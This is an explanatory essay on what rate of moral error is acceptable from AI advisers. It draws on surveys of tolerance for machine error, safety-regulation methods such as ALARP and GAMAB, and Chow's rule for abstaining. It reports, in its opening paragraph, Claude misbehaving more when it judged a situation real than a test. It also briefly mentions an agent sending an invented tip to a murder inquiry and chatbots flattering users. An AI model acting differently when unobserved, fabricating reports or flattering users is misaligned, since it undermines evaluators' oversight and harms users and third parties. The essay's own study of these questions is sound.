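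Tests avoid some of these problems because the developer knows what each case contains, but a model may behave differently in a test. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic asked Claude to judge, before acting, whether a situation was a test or real. Claude misbehaved more often when it said the situation was real. A test could therefore make a model look safer than it is, although the deliberately difficult tests above exaggerate how badly it behaves in ordinary use.

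### A million errors a week

If a billion people each asked an AI one morally loaded question a week and it answered 99.9% of the questions correctly, it would make a million errors a week, or 52 million a year. By the 3/n rule, a developer could show that the error rate is below 0.1% with about 3,000 error-free test cases, but the system could still be making almost a million errors a week.

Situations that are rare for any one user are also common at this scale. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Sharma and colleagues put the number of weekly users above 800 million, which implies at least 1.2 million such people a week. If 1% of them got a harmful reply, that would be 12,000 people a week.

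The total helps developers and regulators plan for the consequences of errors. If one in a thousand of the AI's million weekly errors caused lasting harm, someone would have to find and help a thousand people a week. But the total can't show whether AI does worse than people would. If the same billion people asked friends who were wrong 1% of the time, they would get ten million wrong answers a week.

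### Is there a human rate to compare?

Of these studies, only the one by Cheng and colleagues has a usable human comparison. On open-ended requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned 39% of the time, counting only explicit positions, and the models' rate was 48% higher on average. But the human replies came from top-voted Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, who may be more critical than a friend would be. The 39% also isn't an error rate, because many of the users may have deserved the endorsement.

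OpenAI compared its updated model with older models, and Anthropic's guidance study compared Claude with earlier versions. Neither measured how often people would make the same mistakes. OpenAI could measure this by having clinicians reply to the same difficult conversations under normal time pressure, then having other clinicians grade all the replies without knowing who or what wrote them. A similar study of relationship advice could grade replies from users' friends, who also tend to hear only one side of the story.

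A human baseline is harder to define for agents. People also send false tips to the police, but their rate would be a poor comparison because some of them mean to deceive. A closer comparison would be the share of workers hired to try out random web pages who would send an invented tip to a murder inquiry. That share is probably very small, but the Philadelphia case isn't enough to estimate it or how often Claude would do the same.

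## How much error do people accept from machines?

People often accept less error from a machine than from a person doing the same job. The surveys that measure how much error people will accept concern X-rays and driving. On moral decisions, researchers have mostly asked whether a machine should decide at all.

### X-rays and car crashes

An AI that diagnosed knee osteoarthritis from X-rays at a Copenhagen hospital got its first patient wrong, and the team wondered how many such mistakes to allow. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports a poll of the radiology department, taken at a morning conference. The researchers asked how often radiologists and radiographers "may" make mistakes in their reports on knee osteoarthritis, and how often "AI models" may. Forty-five people answered both questions. The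 poll was open to the department's secretaries and administrators as well as its radiologists.

The average acceptable error rate was 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI. Those figures leave out one respondent, who would have allowed people 30% and the AI 80%. Including that answer would narrow the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3.

In an earlier test, the AI had erred on 13% of cases, about twice the staff's limit for AI. People reading the same kind of X-ray in research settings had erred on 10–14%, close to the staff's limit for people. The staff may have accepted the human errors they were used to. The poll was also informal and limited to one department, and everyone answered the question about people first.

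The surveys about driving are much larger. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies with 4,566 people in total. The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting the data. In the first study, 1,745 Americans said how safe a driver would have to be before they would accept a ride, on a scale from 0% (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100% (no accidents). Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human Uber or Lyft driver.

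Only 11% of participants would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. People were no more willing to ride with a human driver who was 10% safer, so this result doesn't show a double standard. A significant difference appeared only at higher levels of safety, where more people accepted the human driver than the equally safe car. In the third study, participants on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

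Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various rates of road deaths, half of them for self-driving cars and half for human-driven ones. According to the press release *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018), the respondents were a convenience sample from the Chinese city of Tianjin and wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-driving vehicles against human drivers*, found the same demand in later studies in China and South Korea.

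The Tianjin survey answers would be a strange basis for a legal limit. Half of the respondents would accept self-driving cars only at a death rate 350 times lower than the current global rate of 17.4 per 100,000 people, or about one death per two million. If the four-to-five-fold ratio holds at that level, half would accept human driving only if it were 70 to 90 times safer than it is now. Yet people travel on today's roads every day, so their answers are a poor guide to the risks they accept in practice.

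### Should a machine decide?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked people what rate of moral mistakes they would tolerate from an AI. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) covers a related subject, but it had people rate whole uses of AI, such as triaging hospital patients or helping to resolve personal conflicts.

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray asked Americans and Canadians to rate how acceptable it was for a person or a machine to make various life-changing decisions, from 1 to 5, with 5 the most acceptable. Each participant read about only one of the two.

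| Decision | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Drone strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Risky surgery, after which a child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery, after which a child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

People preferred the human even when the machine made the same choice and the child recovered. The drone and failed-surgery descriptions may have exaggerated the gap, because they called the machine "totally lacking in emotional compassion". When Bigman and Gray repeated the drone study without this phrase, the gap shrank only slightly, from 1.28 points to 1.12.

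Another of their experiments, on the same surgery, gave error rates. The surgery could save a child from paralysis but had a 5% chance of killing him, and participants chose whether a doctor or a computer should decide. When both had a 75% record of good outcomes, 7% chose the computer. When the computer's record was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose the computer. The other 28% chose the doctor, whose decisions turned out badly five times as often.

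But the record made no significant difference when people in a separate group each rated only the doctor or only the computer, even though they all knew that doctors averaged 75%. People seem to give error rates much more weight when they have to choose between two options. A regulator who polls people only on whether machines should make moral decisions therefore can't learn what error rate the public would accept.

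These records also measure outcomes, which are an imperfect guide to moral error. Approving a child's operation with a 5% risk of death can be the right decision even if the child dies.

### Accidents and unfairness

People judge machines more harshly than humans for some actions but not others. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) gave 5,904 people in the United States dozens of scenarios, randomly describing the same action as a person's or a machine's. Participants judged machines more harshly for accidents and physical harm, but judged people more harshly for unfairness, such as biased hiring. In another example from this research, published by the World Economic Forum (2021), people thought it worse for a human songwriter to plagiarise lyrics than for a robot.

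Hidalgo explains the pattern in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*. In his team's statistical model, people judge a machine's action mostly by the harm it does, and a person's action by the harm multiplied by how intentional it looks. Suppose two acts each do 0.8 units of harm, but one looks accidental (intention 0.1) and the other deliberate (0.9). In a simplified version of the model, a person would get a wrongness score of 0.08 for the accident and 0.72 for the deliberate act, while a machine would get the same score for both.

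This suggests that people would tolerate fewer errors from an AI that might accidentally get someone hurt than from one that might reject job applicants unfairly. Tolerating more errors in hiring could be a problem, because an applicant loses the job whether or not anyone intended the bias.

People may also disagree about which of a machine's verdicts are errors. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* recounts that in one set of studies, people found it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four. Another study found no difference, and Hidalgo and colleagues found only a slight, statistically insignificant effect when they repeated the original experiment with 200 people. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, report that people expect utilitarian verdicts from artificial advisers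 but distrust advisers who give them.

### Enforcing rules and making them

People respond better to AI when its job is to apply rules that someone else made. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments about companies that could raise their profits by relaxing their ethical standards. People viewed the company more favourably when an AI checked compliance than when a human did. For example, their average intention to buy the company's running shoes was 4.88 out of 7 with the AI and 4.53 with an executive.

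In the fifth experiment, 302 Americans rated whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical outcomes, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). The average was 46.9 for enforcing existing labour standards and 34.5 for deciding what the standards should be. The first average is close enough to 50 that chance could explain the difference, so people saw the AI as roughly equal to a human at enforcing rules but worse at making them.

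Nyilasy and colleagues think people trust AI to enforce rules because it has nothing to gain from cheating. When participants explained their ratings, 35% of the enforcement group gave this reason, compared with 18% of the rule-making group. In a more direct test, some participants learned that the AI or executive had previously put profit before ethics, which should have removed the AI's advantage if they are right. The advantage stayed about the same, but the test was inconclusive because participants still suspected the executive's motives more than the AI's.

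### Which mistake matters

People can care more about whom a mistake endangers than about how often it occurs. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) reports three experiments in which people rated an AI that was supposed to mark every person near a railway line. In the first, 33 participants saw 48 sequences of ten images each. A video had told them that the AI could detect people but not judge danger. They still rated it much lower when the person it missed was in the train's path. The table shows average ratings out of 100 when the missed person was relatively hard to see.

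| Position of the person the AI missed | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Out of the train's path, over 80 metres away | 82 |
| Out of the train's path, under 40 metres away | 69 |
| In the train's path, over 80 metres away | 62 |
| In the train's path, under 40 metres away | 36 |

Position changed ratings by up to 46 points. The number of images in which the AI missed someone mattered much less. Ratings averaged 69 when it missed a person in two of the ten images and 56–58 when it did so in three or more, with no significant difference between three images and all ten.

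Participants also rated each image separately, and they rated a whole sequence lower than the average of its images. When the missed person was easy to see, the whole sequence scored 54, while its images averaged 69. People seem to have given the bad moments extra weight, which an ordinary error rate does not do.

The sequences may have differed in ways other than position, and nobody rated a human lookout who made the same mistakes. Still, the results suggest that people might react similarly to moral errors. A chatbot that wrongly excuses a hundred rude remarks could keep more of its users' trust than one that wrongly excuses a single beating.

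### Why people ask more of machines

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm even when it performs at least as well as a person. Shariff and colleagues note that researchers had already found it in medical diagnosis and in predictions of student performance. The stricter demands on self-driving cars fit the pattern, but the term does not explain why people behave this way.

Lower trust may partly explain why people accept less risk from machines. When Liu, Wang and Vincent described a self-driving car and a human-driven one as equally safe, people accepted less risk from the self-driving car because they trusted it less, not because it provoked stronger negative feelings.

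Bigman and Gray suggest that people want moral decisions to come from a mind that can think and feel. Participants saw less of both abilities in machines, and this partly explained why they rated machines lower. But giving the computer an expressive voice and having it describe its emotions made it seem more able to feel without making it more acceptable as a decision-maker. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, in *Why people judge humans differently from machines?*, likewise found that people judged a machine more like a human when it seemed more able to plan and act, but not when it seemed more able to feel.

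A second candidate is the better-than-average effect, in which most people believe they are better than most others. In the first driving study, the median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Many respondents could be partly right, because most drivers are safer than the average if a few bad drivers cause most accidents. The second study avoided this problem by asking people to rank themselves, and the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers.

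People who rated their own driving higher also demanded more of self-driving cars, but the third study casts doubt on whether their self-ratings caused those demands. Telling people about the better-than-average effect lowered their rating of their own driving from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They then demanded less of human drivers, but not significantly less of self-driving cars. Overconfidence may explain why people demand so much of any driver, but it doesn't seem to explain why they demand more of self-driving cars than of human drivers.

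Lack of control could also make people less tolerant of error from machines. Shariff and colleagues cite a review that found people trust an algorithm less when they feel less control over its decisions. When Bigman and Gray let 100 people choose who should decide about the child's surgery, 64 wanted the doctor to decide with the computer's advice, 32 wanted the doctor alone and only 4 wanted the computer alone. But passengers have little control over a taxi driver either, and people still demanded more of the self-driving car.

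The evidence that people mind having no one to blame is weaker. In *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, one participant wrote that "individuals" who can't be held accountable shouldn't make moral decisions. Hidalgo and colleagues found that when people delegate work to an AI, observers shift responsibility up the chain of command, so they still blame someone, though that person may be far from the decision. None of these studies varied who would be held responsible for a mistake and then measured how many mistakes people would accept.

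People also dislike harm from something that was supposed to protect them. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two vaccines, one with a 2% chance of not working and another with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Participants were willing to choose the first, even though its total chance of failure was about twice as high. An AI advertised as safer or fairer than people could provoke the same reaction when it fails.

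### A bias or a reasonable demand?

If the extra demands are a bias, policy should try to correct them, because rejecting a machine that makes fewer mistakes means more people suffer from mistakes. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by the research institute RAND that introducing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. People also ignored a computer's better record when they rated it alone but not when they had to choose, which looks like a bias too.

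The demands could instead be a reasonable response to things that an error count leaves out. Müller's participants cared whether the missed person was in danger, which any sensible measure of severity would include. Lenskjold and colleagues point out that many medical AI systems can't learn from their mistakes, so a system that misreads an X-ray on day one will misread it again on day 100. They also ask whether people should tolerate an AI whose mistakes are as frequent as human ones but different in kind. It can also be reasonable to doubt a stated safety record, since proving that a self-driving car is safer than human drivers may take billions of miles of driving. There are also philosophical arguments for holding machines to a stricter standard even when they do no more harm than people.

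An experiment could help separate the two explanations. Participants would see the error rates of a human and an AI, then choose which should decide a set of moral cases. The researchers would then make the two more alike, one feature at a time: how serious their mistakes are, whether a named person must answer for them, and whether the decision-maker learns from them. If people accepted the same error rate from both once these features matched, their earlier demand for fewer errors from the AI would have been reasonable. If they still demanded a lower error rate from the AI, the remaining gap could be bias.

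People may also object to machines for reasons that have nothing to do with errors. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military dilemmas, found that some participants distrusted a robot's moral reasoning even when its advice matched their own thinking. Researchers could identify such people by offering a choice between a human and an AI that never makes a mistake. Anyone who still chose the human would be objecting to machines making moral decisions at all, whatever their error rate.

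## How can an acceptable error rate be calculated?

Surveys have not established what rate of moral error people would accept from an AI. Safety engineers and regulators have methods for setting acceptable levels of other kinds of harm, and some of these methods also work for moral decisions.

### Weighting errors by harm

The simplest method is to estimate the expected harm of a decision. Multiply the rate of each kind of error by its severity weight, then add the results:

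expected harm = (rate of minor errors × their weight) + (rate of grave errors × their weight)

Suppose an AI and a group of people give advice on the same cases. Excusing a rude remark is a minor error with a weight of 1, and advising someone to ignore a beating is a grave error with a weight of 100.

| | Minor errors | Grave errors | All errors | Expected harm per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
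| AI | 2% | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12 |
| People | 6% | 0.02% | 6.02% | 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08 |

The AI would make about a third as many errors as people but do 50% more harm, because it would make 1,000 grave errors in a million decisions, compared with 200 for people.

The same formula can give an acceptable error rate. If the AI's minor error rate stays at 2%, it does as much harm as people when its grave error rate is 0.06%, because 0.02 + 0.0006 × 100 = 0.08. By the 3/n rule, showing that the grave error rate is below 0.06% would take about 5,000 cases without a grave error.

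The result depends heavily on the weights. If a grave error is only 50 times as bad as a minor one, the AI and the people do equal harm, and at any lower weight the AI does less.

Weights can also reverse a comparison based on real data. In Skorski and Landowska's comparison, models missed less moral content than people but raised more false alarms. If half of 1,000 texts have moral content and a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, the models' weighted error total is about 900 and the people's is about 770, although the models make far fewer errors. People do better than the models once a false alarm is more than about 5.5 times as bad as a miss. A platform that punished users for flagged posts might well choose a higher weight, but a researcher counting moral language would have little reason to.

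### How sure should an AI be before it condemns someone?

Weights also determine how much evidence a verdict needs. Take the friend who may have stolen a car, and let p be the probability that he did. Advising the user to report him does harm only if he is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a false positive. Advising the user to leave it alone does harm only if he is guilty, so its expected cost is p × the cost of a false negative. Reporting him is the better advice when

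p > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take this to mean that a false accusation is ten times as bad as a missed theft, the threshold for reporting a friend is a 10 / (10 + 1) = 10/11, or about 91%, probability of guilt. If eleven friends each had this probability of guilt, ten would be guilty on average, and reporting all eleven would do as much harm as reporting none.

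Blackstone had criminal punishment in mind, and other moral decisions call for other ratios. If a message might be a sign of suicidal plans, a false positive may mean only an unneeded offer of help. If missing a real plan is at least ten times as bad as making an unneeded offer, the AI should offer help when the probability of a real plan is above 1/11, or about 9%. So using a single confidence threshold for all moral decisions would be a mistake.

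The formula works only if the AI's probabilities are well calibrated. Suppose an AI is 91% confident that each of 100 people is guilty, but only 70 of them are. Accusing all 100 would do 30 × 10 = 300 units of harm, while accusing nobody would do 70. The formula also assumes that the AI must choose one of two verdicts, but it could often abstain, which would do some harm too.

### As low as reasonably practicable

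An AI that does less harm than people may still make errors that its developer could easily prevent. British health and safety law addresses this problem by requiring employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the law, takes its definition from a 1949 court case about a coal mine. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that an employer must take a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. For example, an employer would not have to spend £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees, but would have to spend it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

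The test resembles the Learned Hand formula in American negligence law, but it favours safety, because it can require measures that cost more than their benefits are worth. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, discussed how far costs can exceed benefits before a chemical site no longer has to adopt a measure. It assumed that this maximum ratio of cost to benefit starts at 1 and rises with the risk, and it mentioned 10 as a suggested upper limit.

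A developer could apply this test to a second AI model that checks any reply advising a user to cut off a relative. Suppose the check costs £300,000 a year and prevents harm worth £100,000. The check would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but a regulator that allowed costs of up to five times the benefit would require it. A full calculation would also count the good advice that the check blocked by mistake.

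Inspectors seldom need such a calculation, because they can usually compare an employer's precautions with recognised good practice. Anthropic halved Claude's sycophancy on a test of relationship advice, which is some evidence that other AI developers could do the same. But HSE does not treat a precaution as compulsory just because a few companies have adopted it. Somebody would first have to evaluate the training method and recognise it as good practice.

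ALARP applies only within limits. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives these guidelines for one person's risk of death in a year:

| Annual risk of death | Guideline |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | Unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons |
| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Tolerable if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
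| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

HSE does not apply these figures rigidly, and its decisions rarely depend on the upper limits. Even in construction, the death rate in 1999–2000 was about 1 worker in 21,000, far below the limit for workers.

These limits apply to a person's risk over a year, which is a useful measure for AI too. Someone who asks a chatbot 50 moral questions a year, each with a 0.1% chance of a gravely wrong answer, has about a 5% chance of getting at least one such answer that year. Reducing that chance to 1 in 10,000 would require an error rate of about 1 in 500,000 per answer. HSE's figures would be too strict for most moral errors, since few are as bad as a death. But a developer that reports only the error rate per answer can make the risk to a frequent user look small.

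### At least as good as the existing system

French engineers use a rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*), which *Different Types of Risk Analysis* (2018) defines as offering a level of risk at least as good as that of an equivalent existing system. French law applies a version of this rule, called GAME, to automated road transport. Under GAME, the overall level of safety for passengers, staff and third parties must be at least equivalent to the existing level or to that of comparable systems, according to the *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025) from STRMTG, the French government's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport.

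The AI in the worked example fails this test because its expected harm is 0.12 and people's is 0.08. If its developer cut its rate of grave errors to 0.06%, the AI would pass the test for overall harm, but it would still make grave errors three times as often as people.

The rule also needs something to compare the AI with. An AI that reviewed research proposals could be compared with an ethics committee. But a chatbot that somebody consults at three in the morning might be replacing a friend, a search engine or no advice at all. When no comparable transport system exists, French law allows a dedicated safety study instead. A chatbot's developer could similarly study what happened to users who took its advice.

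Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the transport minister appointed, set a slightly higher standard. It concluded that licensing automated vehicles is justifiable only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers, which it called a "positive balance of risks". If the balance is positive, the risks that technology can't remove are no reason to keep the vehicles off the road. An AI that did exactly as much harm as people would meet the French standard but not the German one.

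Another rule, minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), compares the risk of death from a new technology with the risk people already face, instead of with the risk from the system it replaces. Global Railway Review describes it as a limit on the risk to each individual. The rule could give a usable limit for an AI's moral errors only if researchers knew how often people are gravely wronged in ordinary life, for example by a false accusation from someone they know.

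### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and at making the roads safer than they would otherwise be. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten principles, such as obeying traffic laws and responding to hazards early. According to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026), the consultation on these principles was open until 9 September 2026, and the final version is due to go before Parliament in 2027.

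A careful and competent driver is safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. Some respondents to an earlier consultation still thought this standard was too low for a machine. The Department for Transport decided against a higher standard because nobody had defined one in a measurable way and because it could delay vehicles that would save lives.

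The Department also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early trials will be too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, collision records are incomplete, and the results would come too late to help decide whether to allow the vehicle on the road. The principles instead describe behaviour that officials can test beforehand. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, which would define a careful and competent driver as someone skilled enough to start training as a driving examiner.

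For moral decisions, the AI would be compared with a careful and competent adviser, which could greatly lower the acceptable error rate. Suppose half of people's minor errors in the worked example come from tiredness or misreading. Careful people would then make minor errors in 3% of decisions and do 0.05 units of harm per decision instead of 0.08. To match them, the AI would have to cut its rate of grave errors to 0.03%, half the rate that would match people in general.

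Evaluators can also test a chatbot's behaviour when nobody agrees on the right verdict. A careful adviser who hears one side of a quarrel would notice that the other side is missing, ask about facts that could change the answer and avoid diagnosing somebody they have never met. Evaluators can score a chatbot on each of these, whatever it finally advises. But good behaviour doesn't guarantee good verdicts, so these tests should supplement error rates on clear cases.

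### A margin for uncertainty

By the 3/n rule, an AI that makes no grave errors in 1,000 test cases could still have a true grave-error rate of up to 0.3%. If each grave error has a weight of 100, that rate would add 0.3 to the AI's expected harm, almost four times the human total in the worked example.

Self-driving cars have the same problem. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, points out in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* that no company yet has enough data for a statistically credible conclusion about its rate of fatal crashes. Koopman has argued elsewhere for designing cars that are expected to be 100 times as safe as human drivers. Mistakes in predicting safety and changes in driving conditions could easily make the cars ten times less safe than expected. The remaining factor of ten would allow for bad luck, lawsuits,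 hostile news coverage and the public's demand for cars much safer than human drivers.

Lawsuits and bad publicity mostly hurt the company, so they are weaker reasons for a regulator to require a margin than uncertainty about safety is. That uncertainty is at least as strong a reason in the case of moral errors, which are harder to detect than crashes.

A tenfold margin would limit the AI in the worked example to an expected harm of 0.008. If grave errors accounted for half of that, their rate could be no more than 0.004%, and showing this would take about 75,000 cases without a grave error. A fixed margin could also rule out an AI that does a fifth as much harm as people, leaving users to rely on people instead.

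Regulators could instead judge the AI by the upper end of the plausible range for its error rate. The margin would then start large and shrink as evidence accumulated. After 1,000 cases without a grave error, they would assume a rate of 0.3%, and after 100,000, 0.003%. This approach accounts for the uncertainty from having too few cases, but not for the risk that users will ask about situations the test left out, so some extra margin would still make sense for a system in a new setting.

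### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act regulates both the accuracy and the remaining risk of "high-risk" AI systems, which include tools for screening job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and their instructions must state that level, but the Act sets no minimum. These duties apply from December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk and from August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

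The European Commission's *Article 9* covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers must remove or reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, and any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Providers must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance to suit its purpose.

A company selling a hiring tool could therefore decide beforehand that the tool may wrongly reject no more than 2% of qualified applicants, then test it against that limit. Choosing the limit in advance stops the company from changing it after seeing the results, but it doesn't show that 2% is low enough. These rules probably wouldn't cover an AI that gives advice on friendships or family quarrels, unless it was part of a high-risk system.

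None of these British, French, German or EU rules sets a maximum rate of ethical errors. HSE gives numbers for deaths, but the British government declined to set a number even for collisions, which are much easier to count than moral mistakes.

### Who chooses the weights?

Severity weights are moral judgments, so a calculation based on them can't settle a dispute between people who weigh the errors differently. Safety engineers have the same difficulty. HSE acknowledges that there are no generally agreed values for comparing a child's death with an elderly person's, or death from a dreaded disease such as cancer with other deaths. Moral advice raises comparisons at least as hard. Wrongly telling a woman that her husband is abusive could end a good marriage, while missing real abuse could lead to her death.

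If an AI makes fewer errors of every kind than people do, it does less harm whatever weights are used. The AI in the worked example would meet this condition if its developer reduced its grave errors to below 0.02%. When an AI makes fewer errors of some kinds but more of others, researchers can report the weight at which the ranking changes. For example, they could report that the AI does less harm only if a grave error is less than 50 times as bad as a minor one. Readers can then apply their own view of how much worse a grave error is.

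A regulator still has to choose, and a public process would make its choice more legitimate than one a developer made privately. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* reports on workshops where members of the public discussed the "careful and competent" standard. Participants tended to describe good driving in terms of behaviour rather than statistics. People may likewise find it easier to say which of two mistakes is worse than to give either a number, and researchers could estimate weights from many such comparisons.

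A public process can also produce unjust weights. In the Moral Machine experiment, people slightly preferred to spare women over men and fit people over overweight people. The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving ruled out any distinction by age, gender or physical condition when an accident is unavoidable. A regulator could set similar limits before asking the public, so that an insult to an unpopular group never counts for less than the same insult to anyone else.

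### Rights and totals

If harms are added up, small benefits to many people can outweigh a serious wrong to one. Koopman illustrates the problem with an imaginary country where self-driving cars cut annual road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Few people would call that result acceptable, despite the lower total. The German commission prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but said that programming cars to reduce the overall number of injuries may be justifiable.

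The problem is worse when the people at risk are not the ones who benefit. Waisman, in *At Risk with No Benefit*, gives the example of someone who breathes a factory's pollution without benefiting from it. Similarly, when a chatbot flatters its user, the user enjoys the reply while their absent partner suffers from it.

Separate limits can protect people from such trade-offs. Koopman proposes that a self-driving car should meet several requirements at once, including causing no more harm overall than human drivers, not shifting risk onto any identifiable group, and not driving recklessly. Doing very well on one requirement could not make up for failing another.

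In the worked example, a regulator could require that the AI do no more harm overall than people and make no more grave errors. The AI would then have to cut its grave error rate from 0.1% to 0.02%, not just to 0.06%. The regulator could apply the same limit to each group of people affected, since an overall rate of 0.02% might mean a rate of 0.2% for a tenth of them and zero for the rest.

These limits can rule out an AI that would do less harm than people. An AI that made 0.1% minor errors and 0.021% grave ones would do 0.022 units of harm per decision, about a quarter as much as people, but would narrowly exceed the limit on grave errors. A utilitarian would approve it anyway. Someone who thinks rights take priority over total harm could reasonably refuse, but should admit that refusing leaves more people worse off.

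An absolute limit is one that an AI may not exceed, however few minor errors it makes. The limit need not be zero. No human adviser could meet a limit of zero, and no finite test could show that an AI had met it.

### Cases with no agreed answer

Crashes are easy to count because nearly everyone agrees that they are bad. In contested cases, such as whether to help a dying relative end her life, people disagree about which choices are errors, so there is no agreed count to add to a total of expected harm. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving similarly concluded that nobody could program choices between one human life and another in an ethically unquestionable way.

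Regulators can avoid this problem by setting separate limits for clear and contested cases. On clear cases, they can calculate expected harm and limit grave errors as above. On contested cases, they can count the failures that both sides would recognise, such as contradicting an earlier answer to the same question, breaking a law or presenting one side's view as settled fact. For example, advising against assisted suicide would not in itself count as an error, but telling the user that all informed people agreed with that advice would.

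Separate limits for clear and contested cases give developers a reason to label the cases their AI fails as contested. If an AI fails 40 of 1,000 clear cases, its error rate is 4%. If the developer then relabels 20 of those 40 cases as contested, the rate falls to about 2%, although the AI's answers haven't changed. People independent of the developer should therefore sort the cases before the AI answers any of them.

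## When should an AI decline to judge?

An AI that is unsure of a moral verdict doesn't have to give one. It can abstain by saying it doesn't know, by asking for missing facts, or by deferring, which means passing the case to a person who must decide it. Abstaining prevents some wrong verdicts but also withholds some right ones, so whether the AI should abstain depends on how the harm of an error compares with the harm of giving no answer.

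### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for this choice in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper about machines that recognise patterns. The rule compares two expected costs. A verdict does harm only if it is wrong, so its expected cost is the chance of error multiplied by the cost of an error. Abstaining has a fixed cost. Giving a verdict is therefore better when

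chance of error < cost of abstaining / cost of an error

Suppose a wrong verdict does 100 units of harm, and abstaining does 5 because the user has to look for advice elsewhere. The AI should give a verdict only if its chance of error is below 5/100, so it needs to be more than 95% confident. If an error did only 20 units of harm, 75% confidence would be enough.

The rule also works when one kind of error is worse than the other. In the example of the friend who may have stolen a car, a false accusation had a harm of 10 and a missed theft had a harm of 1. Suppose abstaining has a harm of 0.5, and let p be the probability that he is guilty. Advising the user to report him is better than abstaining when (1 − p) × 10 < 0.5, which means p is above 95%. Advising the user to leave it alone is better than abstaining when p is below 50%. Between 50% and 95%, the AI should abstain. Without that option,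 it would have recommended reporting him when p was above about 91%.

An AI can follow the rule without exact probabilities because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, it only needs to know which side of the threshold a case is on. For example, an AI that can't tell 96% from 99% can still apply a 95% threshold.

The harm done by abstaining varies, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which the penalty for abstaining can differ from case to case. This matters for moral questions because an AI's silence can hurt people. Suppose a user hears a neighbour being beaten and asks whether to call the police. If the AI declines to answer and the user does nothing, the neighbour suffers for it. If silence would do 60 units of harm and a wrong verdict 100, the AI should answer whenever it is more than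 40% confident in its verdict. An AI that treated abstaining as harmless would abstain whenever it had any doubt.

Needless refusal is also worse for people who can't get help elsewhere. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an injured person who asks friends about the deadline for claiming damages. A friend who has only watched lawyer shows should say "I don't know". But a friend who has just filed a case in the same court might reasonably answer, especially if the deadline is close and the injured person can't afford a lawyer. Under Chow's rule, this friend needs less confidence to answer because the close deadline and the lack of a lawyer make abstaining more harmful.

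### Fewer verdicts, fewer errors

An AI that tends to be less confident when it is wrong can lower its error rate by reducing its coverage, the share of cases on which it gives a verdict. If it errs on 100 of 1,000 cases, for example, abstaining on the cases where it is least certain should bring its error rate on the rest below 10%.

| Cases the AI abstains on | Coverage | Errors left | Error rate on the remaining cases |
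|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 10% |
| 200 | 80% | 30 | 3.75% |
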